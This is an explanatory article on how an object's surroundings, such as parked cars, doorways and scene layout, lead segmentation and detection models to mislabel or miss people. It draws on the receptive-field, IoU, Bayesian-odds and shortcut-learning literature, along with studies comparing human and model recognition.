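# How surroundings mislead scene segmentation and object detection: shadows, doorways and nearby objects as causes of wrong labels

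## How a model labels a scene and why it looks beyond the object

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a model gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or person. Self-driving cars and other robots use the resulting map to tell open ground from things they must not hit. Some mistakes in these maps seem to come from an object's surroundings rather than from the object itself. For example, a car's camera might photograph a person standing between two parked cars, and the model might label the person's pixels as car.

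A model might label a person standing between cars as "car" for several reasons. The cars may hide the person's legs. The person may be far away and cover few pixels, or may wear a coat similar in colour to the cars. The training images may have contained few people in such a spot. Or the surrounding cars may have influenced the label, because in most pictures the area between two areas labelled "car" is also car. Only this last explanation attributes the error to context, which means everything in the image outside the object: other objects, the background, the type of scene and the lighting. Object evidence, by contrast, is the information in the object's own pixels, such as shape, texture, colour and parts.

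An object's surroundings can help a model identify it. Jamali et al. (2025), in their review *Context in object detection*, distinguish semantic context (a sofa is more likely in a living room than in a jungle) from spatial context (a car belongs on the road, not in the sky).

Sometimes "car" is the correct label for a person. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) published 5,000 finely labelled street photographs in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, and their rules count a driver behind the window of a closed car as part of the car. *CorrMem* (2026) quotes guidelines with a similar exception for people inside vehicles. Those guidelines also require a label for every recognisable pedestrian who is at least partly visible, so the person between the parked cars should count as a person even if their legs are hidden.

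### From image to label map

Segmentation networks grew out of networks that classify whole pictures. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) showed how to convert a classifier into a segmentation network. The input is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Every layer slides a small window over the grid below it and, at each position, computes a list of numbers called features from the values inside the window. Some layers move the window several steps at a time, which makes the next grid smaller. In the paper's version based on the classifier VGG16, the last grid has one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction. A final layer computes 21 scores at each cell, one for each of the 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC benchmark and one for background. The network then interpolates these scores to the original image size and assigns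 each pixel the class with the highest score.

Steps of 32 pixels are coarse, and a distant pedestrian may be narrower than one step. Shelhamer and colleagues therefore added skip connections, which also compute scores from earlier, finer grids and add them to the coarse scores. Their finest version works in steps of 8 pixels.

To train such a network, people first label images by hand, pixel by pixel. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher at each pixel. The procedure doesn't restrict where in the image the evidence for a label comes from. If the cars on either side help predict what lies between them, training will strengthen the link between the cars and that label, just as it strengthens the link between the shape of a head and the label "person".

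How far such connections can reach depends on the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the value of a given cell. It grows with depth by a simple rule. If one layer has a window *k′* pixels wide and moves it *s′* pixels at a time, and the next layer has a window *k* cells wide, the two together cover

*k′ + (k − 1)s′*

pixels. Two windows of width 3 that move one step at a time cover 5 pixels, and if the first moves two steps at a time they cover 7. After all its layers the VGG16 version covers 404 pixels in each direction, and another version, built on the classifier GoogLeNet, covers 907. Suppose the person between the cars is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A cell at the person's chest then has a receptive field of 163,216 pixels, of which the person fills about 2.5 percent.

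That share overstates the influence of the surroundings. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre of the field, roughly along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so the pixels with any real effect occupy only a fraction of the nominal area. Cars that touch the person's outline lie well inside that fraction, but the far side of the street may lie outside it.

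An object detector differs from a segmentation network mainly in its output, which is a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Fast R-CNN, the detector that Cordts and colleagues used as a baseline, scores many candidate boxes for every class, then discards the weak ones and the near-duplicates. Unlike a segmentation network, which must label every pixel, a detector can leave a person without a box. Context still affects detectors, because the features inside a box come from layers whose receptive fields extend past the box's edges.

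### Kinds of error and how the scores count them

Labelling the person between the cars as car is a label flip, where the region has the right outline but the wrong class. The flip is easy to overlook on the finished map because the person's region merges with the car regions on both sides. A missed object is one that the model doesn't detect or labels as background, for example by labelling the person's pixels as road or building. A hallucinated object is one that the model reports where there is none. In *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that street-scene models had labelled patches of snow and car as person.

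Error statistics usually cover one class at a time. For the class person, a false negative is a person's pixel that the model gives another label, and a false positive is any other pixel that it labels person. If the model labels a person's pixel as car, the error counts twice, as a false negative for person and a false positive for car.

The usual score for a class is intersection over union, or IoU: the overlap between the predicted region and the true one, divided by the area that the two cover together. With true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) counted in pixels,

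IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, there are 100 false positives and 200 false negatives. The intersection over union (IoU) is 800/(800 + 100 + 200), or about 0.73. The mean IoU over all classes (mIoU) is the main metric on most segmentation benchmarks.

Both figures are calculated from pixel counts, so a small pedestrian has little effect on them. A test set might contain ten people, nine of them close to the camera and covering 10,000 pixels each, and the tenth a child down the street who covers 400. Suppose the model labels the nine perfectly but labels the child as car. The IoU for person is 90,000/90,400, or 99.6 percent. If the cars in the set cover 500,000 pixels, all correctly labelled, the IoU for car drops by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 17 other classes at a perfect score, the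 mIoU is 99.97 percent, even though the model mislabelled one of the ten people.

Cordts and colleagues designed a second score to reveal such losses. It weights each true positive and false negative pixel by the average size of an object in its class, divided by the size of the object the pixel belongs to. The child's 400 pixels then count as much as 10,000 pixels of a nearby adult, and the score for person in the example falls to 90 percent.

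They also ran an experiment that isolates label flips on real photographs. They took the hand-drawn outline of each region, averaged the class scores of a fully convolutional network inside it, and gave the whole region the highest-scoring class. Since the outlines were perfect, only wrong classes could lower the result. Person reached 90.6 percent on ordinary IoU and 68.3 percent on the size-corrected score, while car reached 98.0 and 92.8. So the network flipped the labels of small people much more often than the ordinary figure suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether their surroundings caused these flips, because a network that works in steps of 8 pixels gets little information from a figure 10 pixels wide, whatever is beside it.

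### Why designers wanted context

Small objects are also the best argument for using context. A boat near the horizon may be only a few grey pixels that could be almost anything, but the water around them identifies it as a boat. Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues give this example in *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (2014), which measured how much context helps. They labelled every pixel in 10,103 PASCAL VOC images, including the scenery. They then modified a deformable part model, a type of detector from before the spread of deep networks that matches an object against a template and a set of movable parts. They added four boxes to the model, above, below, left and right of the object. In each box, the detector counted pixels of sky, grass, water, road and other classes, as labelled by a separate segmentation program. It also recorded which of these classes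 occurred anywhere in the image.

Averaged over the 20 object classes, the detector's average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding many objects with few false alarms) rose from 26.6 to 30.8. The gain varied with the size of the object:

| Object size | Without context | With context | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 2.1 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Small | 19.6 | 25.8 | 6.2 |
| Medium | 37.4 | 41.1 | 3.7 |
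| Large | 46.9 | 53.1 | 6.2 |
| Extra large | 37.0 | 46.8 | 9.8 |

Mottaghi and colleagues describe the improvement as largest for very small and very large objects. For very small objects, this is true only as a ratio, because the score more than tripled from almost nothing. The gain for very large objects is more surprising. They explain that the edge of the picture usually cuts off part of a very large object, so a template of the whole no longer fits and the surroundings make up for the missing part. The same reasoning should apply to a person half hidden by a car, though the table sorts objects by size, not by how much of them is hidden. With context, the score for bicycles fell from 49.5 to 48.8, because the regions that supplied the context often spilled over the bicycle's edges.

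Deep networks also make errors in using an object's surroundings. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) starts with the mistakes of a fully convolutional network on ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes with 150 classes. In a picture of a boathouse by a river, the network labelled a boat as a car. The boat looked rather like a car, but cars are seldom found on rivers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the network lacked a way to use the whole scene when labelling an object. If the cars did cause the error in the parking case, this error is the opposite, because the surroundings had too little influence on the label rather than too much.

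"Pyramid Scene Parsing Network" builds on a network whose receptive field was, in theory, larger than the entire image, but earlier measurements had found the effective field to be much smaller. The paper therefore adds a pyramid pooling module, which averages the last grid of features over the whole image, then separately over each cell of a 2×2, a 3×3 and a 6×6 division. This gives 50 averages at four scales. The module enlarges each set to the size of the feature grid and attaches it to the local features, so a grid position in the middle of a boat on a river has an average of the whole picture, including the river, alongside its own features. A last layer computes the class scores from the combined features.

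With the module, mIoU on the ADE20K validation images rose from 37.23 to 41.68 percent. The single average over the whole image, the crudest summary of the scene, was enough to reach 40.07 percent, nearly two thirds of the gain. Because mIoU is averaged over 150 classes, it can rise even when the module introduces new errors, and it can stay high when the model misses a child.

Many later networks use attention instead to draw on distant pixels. For each location, the network compares the features there with those at other locations, turns the comparisons into weights, and mixes in the other features in proportion to those weights. The mixture therefore depends on what is at the location, whereas pooling gives the location the same average regardless. A location on the person might take in a great deal from the adjacent car and almost nothing from the sky. Some designs limit the reach of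 each layer. The Swin Transformer, one of the two models that Singh and colleagues tested, computes attention inside windows and shifts the windows between layers.

### When a useful cue misleads

Early experiments showed that using context can also cause errors. Mottaghi and colleagues compared the 2,000 highest-scoring false detections per class with and without context. Context removed many that were plainly out of place, such as confusions between cats and aeroplanes, but increased confusion between objects that occur in similar settings. *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014) reports a related pattern for a segment classifier. With large windows, the classifier confused classes that surround each other, such as bird with grass and car with road. These errors resemble the parking case, in which a label spreads from an object to its neighbour.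 Smaller windows shifted the mistakes towards things that look alike, and combining both window sizes gave the best segmentation.

Surroundings can mislead a model when their link to a label holds in the training images but not everywhere people use the model. Such a link is a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on one and still works on ordinary test images is a shortcut. Street photographs contain many correlations that a model could use as shortcuts. Cordts and colleagues made a predictor that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label in the training data. It scored 80.0 percent IoU on road and zero on person.

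In pictures taken from a car's dashboard, the sidewalk usually lies towards the sides of the frame. *OASIS* (2023), which describes a system for mapping footpaths, reports that a model trained on such pictures often labelled most of the sidewalk as road when the camera was travelling along the sidewalk. *OASIS* attributes this to where the model had learned to expect sidewalk in the frame. That is plausible, although the camera's distance from the paving and its angle to it probably changed as well.

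Context is a legitimate cue for recognising objects. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, want models that use context where it exists and still recognise objects without it. They distinguish an object without its usual context, such as a keyboard on a desk with no monitor, which a model may miss, from a context without its usual object, such as a monitor with no keyboard, where a model may hallucinate the keyboard. In their tests, a classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard unless a monitor was nearby, and road and sidewalk labels changed when they removed cars from the picture. How much a model should rely on the monitor depends on how clearly the keyboard itself is visible.

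## How much weight the surroundings deserve: theory and comparison with people

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to how much a model should rely on an object's surroundings. In the case of the person between two parked cars, let *o* stand for the pixels of the unclear region and *c* for everything around it. Then

P(person | o, c) / P(car | o, c) = [P(person | c) / P(car | c)] × [P(o | person, c) / P(o | car, c)]

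The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of person against car given all the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the context odds, the number of people for each car among regions with these surroundings. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a person in that spot would look like this divided by how often a car there would.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the region contains something like a head and shoulders, and that such pixels are 100 times as likely to come from a person as from a car. Suppose also that the surroundings favour car by 50 to 1. The posterior odds are then 100 × 1/50, or 2 to 1 for person, which is a probability of 67 percent. If the surroundings had favoured neither label, the probability would have been 99 percent. The surrounding cars make the label much less certain, but it is still correct.

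The result changes if the model counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the 50 to 1 odds come from the car on the left. Cars often park in rows, so there would probably be another car on the right whether the region between them was a car or a person. The second car adds almost no information, and the context odds stay near 50 to 1. A model that treated the two cars as independent cues would multiply 50 by 50 and get 2,500 to 1. The posterior odds would be 100/2,500, and the probability of person would fall to 4 percent.

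A trained network can avoid this mistake, because training adjusts the weights on both cues together. But the final layer of a segmentation network adds up evidence to get its class scores, and when scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, adding scores multiplies the odds. If most training images had a car on only one side of such a region, the network could learn the full weight for each side and then add both weights when the region is in a row of cars.

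### When the wrong label is the best bet

A model can also mislabel the person when its odds are correct. Suppose the person is so far away that the appearance favours "person" by only 8 to 1. The posterior odds of person to car are 8/50, which is a 14 percent probability of a person. Of 100 regions with this appearance and these surroundings, about 86 are cars and 14 are people. Labelling them all "car" produces 14 errors, compared with 86 for "person", so "car" is the best guess.

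All 14 errors are people between cars, though. On an open sidewalk where context favours person by 5 to 1, the same 8 to 1 evidence would give a 98 percent probability that the figure is a person. The model would always recognise a faint figure on the sidewalk and always miss an identical one between parked cars. So a consistent pattern of errors in one setting doesn't prove that a model gives context too much weight.

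The best choice of label also depends on how bad each error would be. Choosing the most probable label treats both errors as equally bad. With probabilities of 86 percent for car and 14 percent for person, a self-driving car should act as if the region were a person if missing a person is more than about six times as bad (86 divided by 14) as mistaking part of a car for a person. A label map that shows only the most probable class leaves out the 14 percent needed for this decision.

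Parked cars can also lower the likelihood ratio by hiding part of the person. A model may then miss the person even if its context odds are right, and giving context less weight would not restore the hidden evidence.

### Why training can overweight context

A model overweights context if the odds it infers from context are more extreme than the real odds where it is used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show how such a fault can escape notice. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule. It did well on ordinary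 test images, which had the same arrangement and couldn't expose the problem because all three rules give the right answer on them. When the arrangement changed, the network did no better than random guessing.

In that network, every pixel position had its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small window everywhere, which Geirhos and colleagues note would have ruled out the location shortcut. It can still learn shortcuts based on context, because its receptive field includes the surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict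 pneumonia from how common it was there, but had learned little about what pneumonia looks like.

One explanation for such results is that networks learn easy features first. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises earlier research as finding that when easier features are enough for correct classification, deep networks tend to learn them instead of the features that make up the object.

We can prove that this happens in a model with only two cues. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means person while a negative one means car. The object cue is always right but faint, with a value of +1 for a person and −1 for a car. The context cue has a value of +10 or −10 and is right in 90 percent of the training images. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, first changes each weight in proportion to the average product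 of the cue and the correct answer (+1 or −1). That average is 1 for the object cue and 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the context cue. Since the context cue is also ten times as large, it contributes 80 times as much to the total as the object cue after the first step. The model then mislabels only the images in which the context cue is wrong, and it mislabels all of them, although the object cue alone would have given the right label every time.

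Further training corrects this model, because the exceptions keep lowering the context weight and raising the object weight until the object cue determines the label of every image. But if the training images contain no exceptions, every step changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 10, and the model never comes to give the object more weight than its surroundings. This is one reason some researchers retrain models on edited images that break the usual link between an object and its setting.

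The proof covers only that small model. A deep network computes its own cues from pixels, and a faint cue may become strong during training. The claim that an early preference for context explains the errors of large segmentation networks is therefore a conjecture. Geirhos and colleagues support it with many examples of failure rather than a proof. They also argue that larger datasets alone don't remove shortcuts, because natural links, such as the one between cows and grass, occur in them too.

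The way training adds up errors may also favour context. For each pixel, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, and training lowers the average over all pixels. Suppose regions between parked cars contain 50 car pixels for every person pixel, and a change in the weights would raise the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.95 on the car pixels but lower it from 0.60 to 0.20 on the person pixels. For every 50 car pixels, the loss falls by 50 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about 2.7, and for the one person pixel it rises by ln(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1. Training therefore favours the change, even though the model now mislabels the person.

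Averaging the loss over pixels doesn't always lead to wrong odds, because this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies among the training pixels. A flexible enough model with unlimited data could improve on the car pixels without getting worse on the person pixels. A real network may have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other, and then the class with more pixels has the advantage. Only experiments can show how often large networks face that tradeoff.

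### Objects in the wrong place

People rely on context too, which is a reason not to treat these errors as peculiar to machines. Bar and Ullman (1996) found in *Spatial context in recognition* that people recognised objects faster and more accurately when the objects were in their proper spatial relations. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed in *Scene Perception*, using an experiment with 96 college students, that people also miss objects that are in the wrong place.

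The students viewed 247 slides of line drawings of scenes such as a street, a kitchen or a farm. Before each slide, a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". The slide then appeared for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for a second eye movement. A dot then marked one position in the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been there. The object was in a normal place in some slides and broke one or more of five relations in others: it floated, let the background show through, was unlikely in that scene (a hydrant in a kitchen), was in an odd position (a hydrant on top of a mailbox), or was the wrong size.

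Students missed 24.9 percent of the normal objects and 45.0 percent of those that broke a relation. When the named object was absent, they also wrongly said "yes" slightly more often if something looked odd, so they weren't simply answering "no" to anything odd. Biederman and colleagues combined both kinds of error in *d′*, a measure of how well people distinguish present from absent objects, where zero means chance. It fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three relations.

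To account for other reasons the misplaced objects might have been harder to see, Biederman and colleagues corrected for each object's size, its distance from the point of gaze and how well nearby lines camouflaged it, and compared the same objects in normal and abnormal places. The miss rate for misplaced objects was still 12.6 percentage points higher. The exception was letting the background show through an object, which did not measurably impair detection.

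The misplaced object didn't make students miss other objects in the same scene, such as a hydrant on the sidewalk when a giant sofa floated over the street. Biederman and colleagues concluded that the students had understood the scene correctly, and that this understanding either interfered with detecting the misplaced object or failed to help. The parking case would work the same way if a model recognised the row of cars correctly and for that reason missed the person in it.

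The students' mistakes don't show that their expectations were unreasonable. Of the 247 slides, 205 contained a misplaced object, a far higher rate than in any real street. Someone whose expectations matched everyday life would do badly on such a set. Similarly, a test with misplaced objects can show that the surroundings changed a model's answer, but showing that the model relies on them too much also requires knowing how often such combinations occur where people use it.

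### People and models on the same pictures

Later experiments gave people and neural networks the same images. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) used photographs of 55 kinds of object and recruited 80 people for each of ten experiments. Participants saw a box marking where the object would appear, then the image, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word for the object. Zhang and colleagues also built a network, CATNet, that processes a crop of the object and the whole picture separately before combining them.

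The surroundings helped more when the object was smaller. For the smallest objects, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole picture as with only the box around the object, and CATNet was 2.5 times as accurate. For the largest, the ratios were only 1.1 and 1.05. This fits the odds calculation, because a large object provides a high likelihood ratio by itself. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce people's accuracy. Replacing the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics removed the benefit and slightly lowered people's accuracy, so they seem to have used the content of the scene rather than those statistics.

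Zhang and colleagues then pasted objects into other photographs. Some of these photographs came from the same category as the original and so suited the object, while others were unsuitable. Both people and CATNet recognized objects less well in an unsuitable scene than with no scene.

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used these pasted images to compare people with four networks. One of them, CRTNet, sets the weight of context case by case. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings, then assigns the object-only prediction a confidence *p*. The final probabilities are *p* times that prediction plus (1 − *p*) times the other, so a clearly visible object can outweigh a misleading scene. The other networks were CATNet, the detector Faster R-CNN with the correct box supplied, and DenseNet, a classifier that received only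 a crop of the object with a few surrounding pixels.

For the largest objects, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | Object alone | Pasted into a suitable scene | Pasted into an unsuitable scene | Drop from suitable to unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 11.7 |
| CRTNet | 83.0 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 21.3 |
| CATNet | 74.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.6 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 9.3 |
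| DenseNet | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 3.7 |

People did worse with an object pasted into a suitable scene than with the object alone, and so did DenseNet, which saw almost none of the scene. Pasting therefore does harm of its own, and unnatural edges are a likely cause. Using the object alone as the baseline includes this harm in the measured effect of an unsuitable scene. That effect was a loss of 18.4 points for people and 16.6 for CRTNet, which seems to support the objection that people depend on context just as much. Comparing suitable with unsuitable scenes removes much of the problem, since both have unnatural edges. By that measure, CRTNet lost nearly twice as much as people, and CATNet nearly three times as much. Faster R-CNN lost slightly less than people, a difference within the margin of error. At all three smaller sizes, too, people lost more than Faster R-CNN and less than CRTNet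 and CATNet. Whether a model relies on context more than people do therefore depends on its design, and the two networks built to use context were the most easily misled by it.

When objects in the pasted-object study appeared alone instead of in the original photograph, people's accuracy on the smallest objects fell from 56.0 to 10.1 percent, while CRTNet's fell from 50.2 to 17.4. Even on the largest objects, people lost 11.3 points, more than any of the four networks. These results conflict with Geirhos and colleagues, who cite earlier studies and write that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks. The short viewing time may explain part of the conflict, because a person with more time could examine the object itself.

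There are other reasons not to compare the scores too closely. People could type any word, while the networks chose from 55 classes. People had a lifetime of visual experience, and Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison close to impossible. The networks are also several years old, so the drops may differ in current models.

To avoid the pasted edges, Bomatter and colleagues also made 15,773 images of virtual apartments. They lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air, moved them to unlikely places or enlarged them two to four times. Each kind of change lowered accuracy for both people and CRTNet, even enlargement, which normally makes objects easier to recognise.

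Across 12 combinations of context and object size, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. A version of CRTNet that predicted from the object crop alone also reached 0.89, so the high correlation doesn't show that CRTNet uses context as people do. Scores can follow a similar pattern partly because small objects are hard for both people and models.

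### Adding human expectations to a detector

People often see roads without cars and rooms without people. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, suggest that this lets people learn what to expect in a setting separately from what an object looks like. Detectors mostly train on images that contain the object and its setting together. If people and detectors learn different things as a result, human expectations should improve a detector.

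Katti and colleagues showed 11 people 650 scenes that contained neither cars nor people. The participants rated how likely each was to appear there and drew a box at the most likely place and size. They agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the average car ratings from two halves of the group. The researchers then trained a model to predict these expectations from a scene's general layout and used a simple classifier to combine the predictions with the detector's confidence score.

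Adding expectations based on the surroundings raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy in deciding whether an image contained a car from 82.4 to 86.2 percent, and whether it contained a person from 80.6 to 82.0 percent. These gains were for scenes similar to the ones the participants had rated. Over all scenes, the gain was about one point. The predicted likelihood of a car raised car accuracy to 85.0 percent by itself, but the predicted likelihood of a person left person accuracy at 80.6 percent. For people, it was more useful to add how high in the picture they were expected to appear.

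This result complicates the claim that networks overweight context, because here a detector gained from using more of it. Both can be true if a detector learns some misleading links and misses some helpful ones. When Katti and colleagues instead added predictions from networks trained on scenes with the objects covered, accuracy rose by only about 0.25 points. They concluded that people learn different things from a scene than networks do. But some of the larger gain may have come from the model that predicted the expectations, since it used features from a separate network trained to classify scenes. Scene labels assigned by hand helped less than the predicted expectations, which counts against that explanation but doesn't exclude it.

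The classifier in this experiment works much like the odds calculation. Where a car was likely, it accepted a weak match, such as a small car far down a road. Where a car was unlikely, it rejected even some strong matches, such as box-like shapes on a building or a bar counter. Katti and colleagues attribute the improvement to these two corrections. But a real car in an unlikely place also needs stronger evidence to be detected, so the classifier can be more accurate on average and still miss more out-of-place objects.

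## Errors seen in ordinary street photographs

Experiments with pasted objects and line drawings can show that surroundings affect recognition, but they may include scenes that are rare on real streets, such as a hydrant on top of a mailbox. Measuring how often models mislabel people between parked cars or in doorways requires counting errors in unedited photographs. Such counts are hard to find for either setting.

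### People between cars and in doorways

The closest case to the person between parked cars is a single example picture in *Semantic Segmentation Masks*, an April 2020 demonstration by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. The model was a U-Net, a type of segmentation network, trained on Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD100K), a large collection of photographs from car-mounted cameras in North America. Early in training, the network labelled the people in the foreground as car, but by the end it labelled them correctly. The demonstration doesn't include a count of such errors or mention whether the people were standing between cars, so we can't tell from this picture how often the error happens or why.

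Models sometimes miss people inside cars. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a tool that searches for groups of similar errors, and tests it on a benchmark in which the groups are already known. One of these, "Person in the car missed", has 249 cases. The tool's best match for it was a group described as "out of focus person", and nine of that group's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the benchmark group. People behind a windscreen often look blurred, so the count doesn't show whether the car or the blur caused the misses. Some of these misses might not be errors on Cityscapes, where a driver behind the window of a closed car is labelled as car.

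Even an example picture is hard to find for people in doorways. This may be partly because BDD100K has labels for building, wall and fence but none for door, so a program can't search the label maps for them. People between cars would be much easier to count. A program could select every person with car pixels on both sides and check how many the model labelled as car.

*What's Outside the Intersection?*, by Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues, classifies errors in a way that would help with such a count. It puts every wrong pixel into one of three groups, separately for each class. Boundary errors lie close to an edge that the model found but drew slightly wrong. Extent errors belong to a region that the model recognised but made much too large or too small. Segment errors belong to a region that the model got entirely wrong. If a model labels the whole person between the cars as car, all of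 those pixels are segment errors for the class person, because the model recognised no part of the person. Most of them are extent errors for the class car, because the predicted car region also covers real cars. If the model made the same mistake with a person standing alone in the road, the pixels would be segment errors for both classes. Pixels that are segment errors for person and extent errors for car would therefore identify cases in which a person has merged with a neighbouring car, though they wouldn't explain the merging.

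Bernhard and colleagues used their classification to compare 17 models on ADE20K, which is not limited to street photographs. The best model reached an mIoU of 58.0 percent. Of the 42 points it lost, segment errors accounted for 27.6, extent errors for 7.9 and boundary errors for 6.6. The older pyramid pooling network lost 30.7 points to segment errors, 15.9 to extent errors and 9.0 to boundary errors. The newer model was much better at outlining things but only slightly better at naming them, so mislabeling whole regions is still a problem.

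### Regions wrongly labelled person or bicycle

The most systematic search for label flips in street photographs is the one by Singh and colleagues, who wanted a method that works without hand-made labels. It relies on several models that connect pictures with text. For the class person, it works as follows:

1. The segmentation model labels every photograph. A program cuts out the rectangle around each region labelled person and discards rectangles smaller than 60 by 60 pixels.
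2. An object detector that takes text prompts, either GroundingDINO or Owl-ViT, looks for a person in each cut-out. If it finds none, the cut-out becomes a suspected error.
3. CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, finds the three other suspects most similar to this one. BLIP-2, a captioning model, then writes a caption for all four.
4. The program calculates three similarities: *σ₁* between the suspect's caption and the three neighbouring pictures, *σ₂* between its caption and theirs, and *σ₃* between its caption and a phrase that means "person". The suspect counts as a systematic error if *σ₁ + σ₂ − σ₃* is at least 0.35.

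The first two similarities are high when several suspects share a subject, such as snow. The third is high when the caption does describe a person, so subtracting it removes some of the detector's mistakes from step 2. Human evaluators then checked whether the suspect and its neighbours shared a subject, whether that subject was something other than a person, and whether the caption described it.

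Singh and colleagues tested two segmentation models built on the UperNet design, one using the convolutional network ConvNeXt to compute its features and the other using the Swin Transformer. Both models labelled patches of snow and car as person, and car parts and other metal objects as bicycle. BLIP-2 described some of the bicycle errors as reflections in water, but the evaluators saw that they were reflections on car bonnets.

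The percentages in the paper measure how well the search worked, not how often the segmentation models failed. In step 2, the detectors correctly judged 65 to 70 percent of the cut-outs labelled person in BDD100K. The final verdicts for person agreed with the evaluators in 83 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the detector and the segmentation model. For bicycle, agreement was 68 to 81 percent and depended heavily on the settings. With GroundingDINO and ConvNeXt, it fell from 80.7 to 56.3 percent when the program compared each suspect with five neighbours instead of three. The findings for person are therefore more reliable, but the paper doesn't include a count of the errors with that label. The two segmentation models were trained on 7,000 of the 8,000 BDD100K photographs, so they probably make more errors on new streets.

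The search can't find the error in the parking case, because if a model labels the person between the cars as car, there is no region labelled person to cut out in step 1. Patches of car labelled person, the reverse error, show that these models confuse the two classes, but they don't show that the models miss people.

The search also cannot show that surroundings caused the errors it finds, because step 1 cuts the surroundings away. A heap of snow on a sidewalk might get the label person because people are common on sidewalks, or because the heap is about the height and shape of a person. Either cause would produce the same cut-out. Singh and colleagues also searched 4,006 photographs from ACDC, a dataset of streets in fog, snow, rain and darkness, and found only errors with no recognisable common subject. If the look of snow were enough to trigger the label person, a dataset with many snowy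 streets should contain more cases of snow labelled person. But ACDC is half the size of the BDD100K set, and captions are probably less reliable on murky pictures, so the search may have missed such cases.

### Reflections, footpaths and a weak model

*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) includes nine failures on Cityscapes photographs. The network predicted each pixel's class, the object it belonged to and its distance from the camera, all from the same features. In one photograph, the network labelled a reflection as a person, and its distance map also showed the shape of a person there. If the reflection was of a real person, its shape and texture were right, so only the surroundings could have revealed the mistake, and the network made too little use of them.

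In two other photographs the network confused road with footpath. Kendall and colleagues call this a common mistake and believe it comes from a lack of contextual reasoning. But the network already had a module for taking in context, with widely spaced windows and an average over the whole image, so distant pixels could affect the label. *OASIS*, the footpath-mapping system, made a similar mistake, which its developers blamed on the model's expectations about where in the frame a sidewalk should be. Both explanations fit the pictures, and testing them would require changing the surroundings or the camera position to see whether the label changed.

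Kendall and colleagues attribute three of the remaining failures in the gallery to rare classes (a bus, a fence and a motorbike) and two to occlusion and to an object too big for the network's receptive field. All nine failures date from 2017 and come from one network, so they show what can go wrong but are not a guide to current models.

A model can also miss people because it is weak. In February 2020, Weights & Biases' *Semantic Segmentation* reported on a series of U-Nets trained on BDD100K. They recognised cars, traffic lights and posts with close to 90 percent accuracy, but the best IoU for humans was 0.018. In the original versions, accuracy on humans stayed at zero throughout. The report attributes this to humans being rare and covering few pixels. Some runs also used as little as 1 percent of the data.

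The pictures from such a model could supply plenty of examples of missed people between cars, but just as many on open sidewalks. The misses also depended heavily on the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features. AlexNet's IoU for humans was about ten times ResNet's, although it drew them as coarse blocks. The misses are therefore little evidence that the street scene caused them. Misses between cars need to be compared with results for people elsewhere, and preferably with a second model's results on the same photographs.

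### Recent searches for groups of missed pedestrians

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from galleries to automatic searches for slices, which are groups of examples that share a feature and have an unusually high error rate. A slice of people between parked cars would suit the parking case, but the published searches define their slices in other ways.

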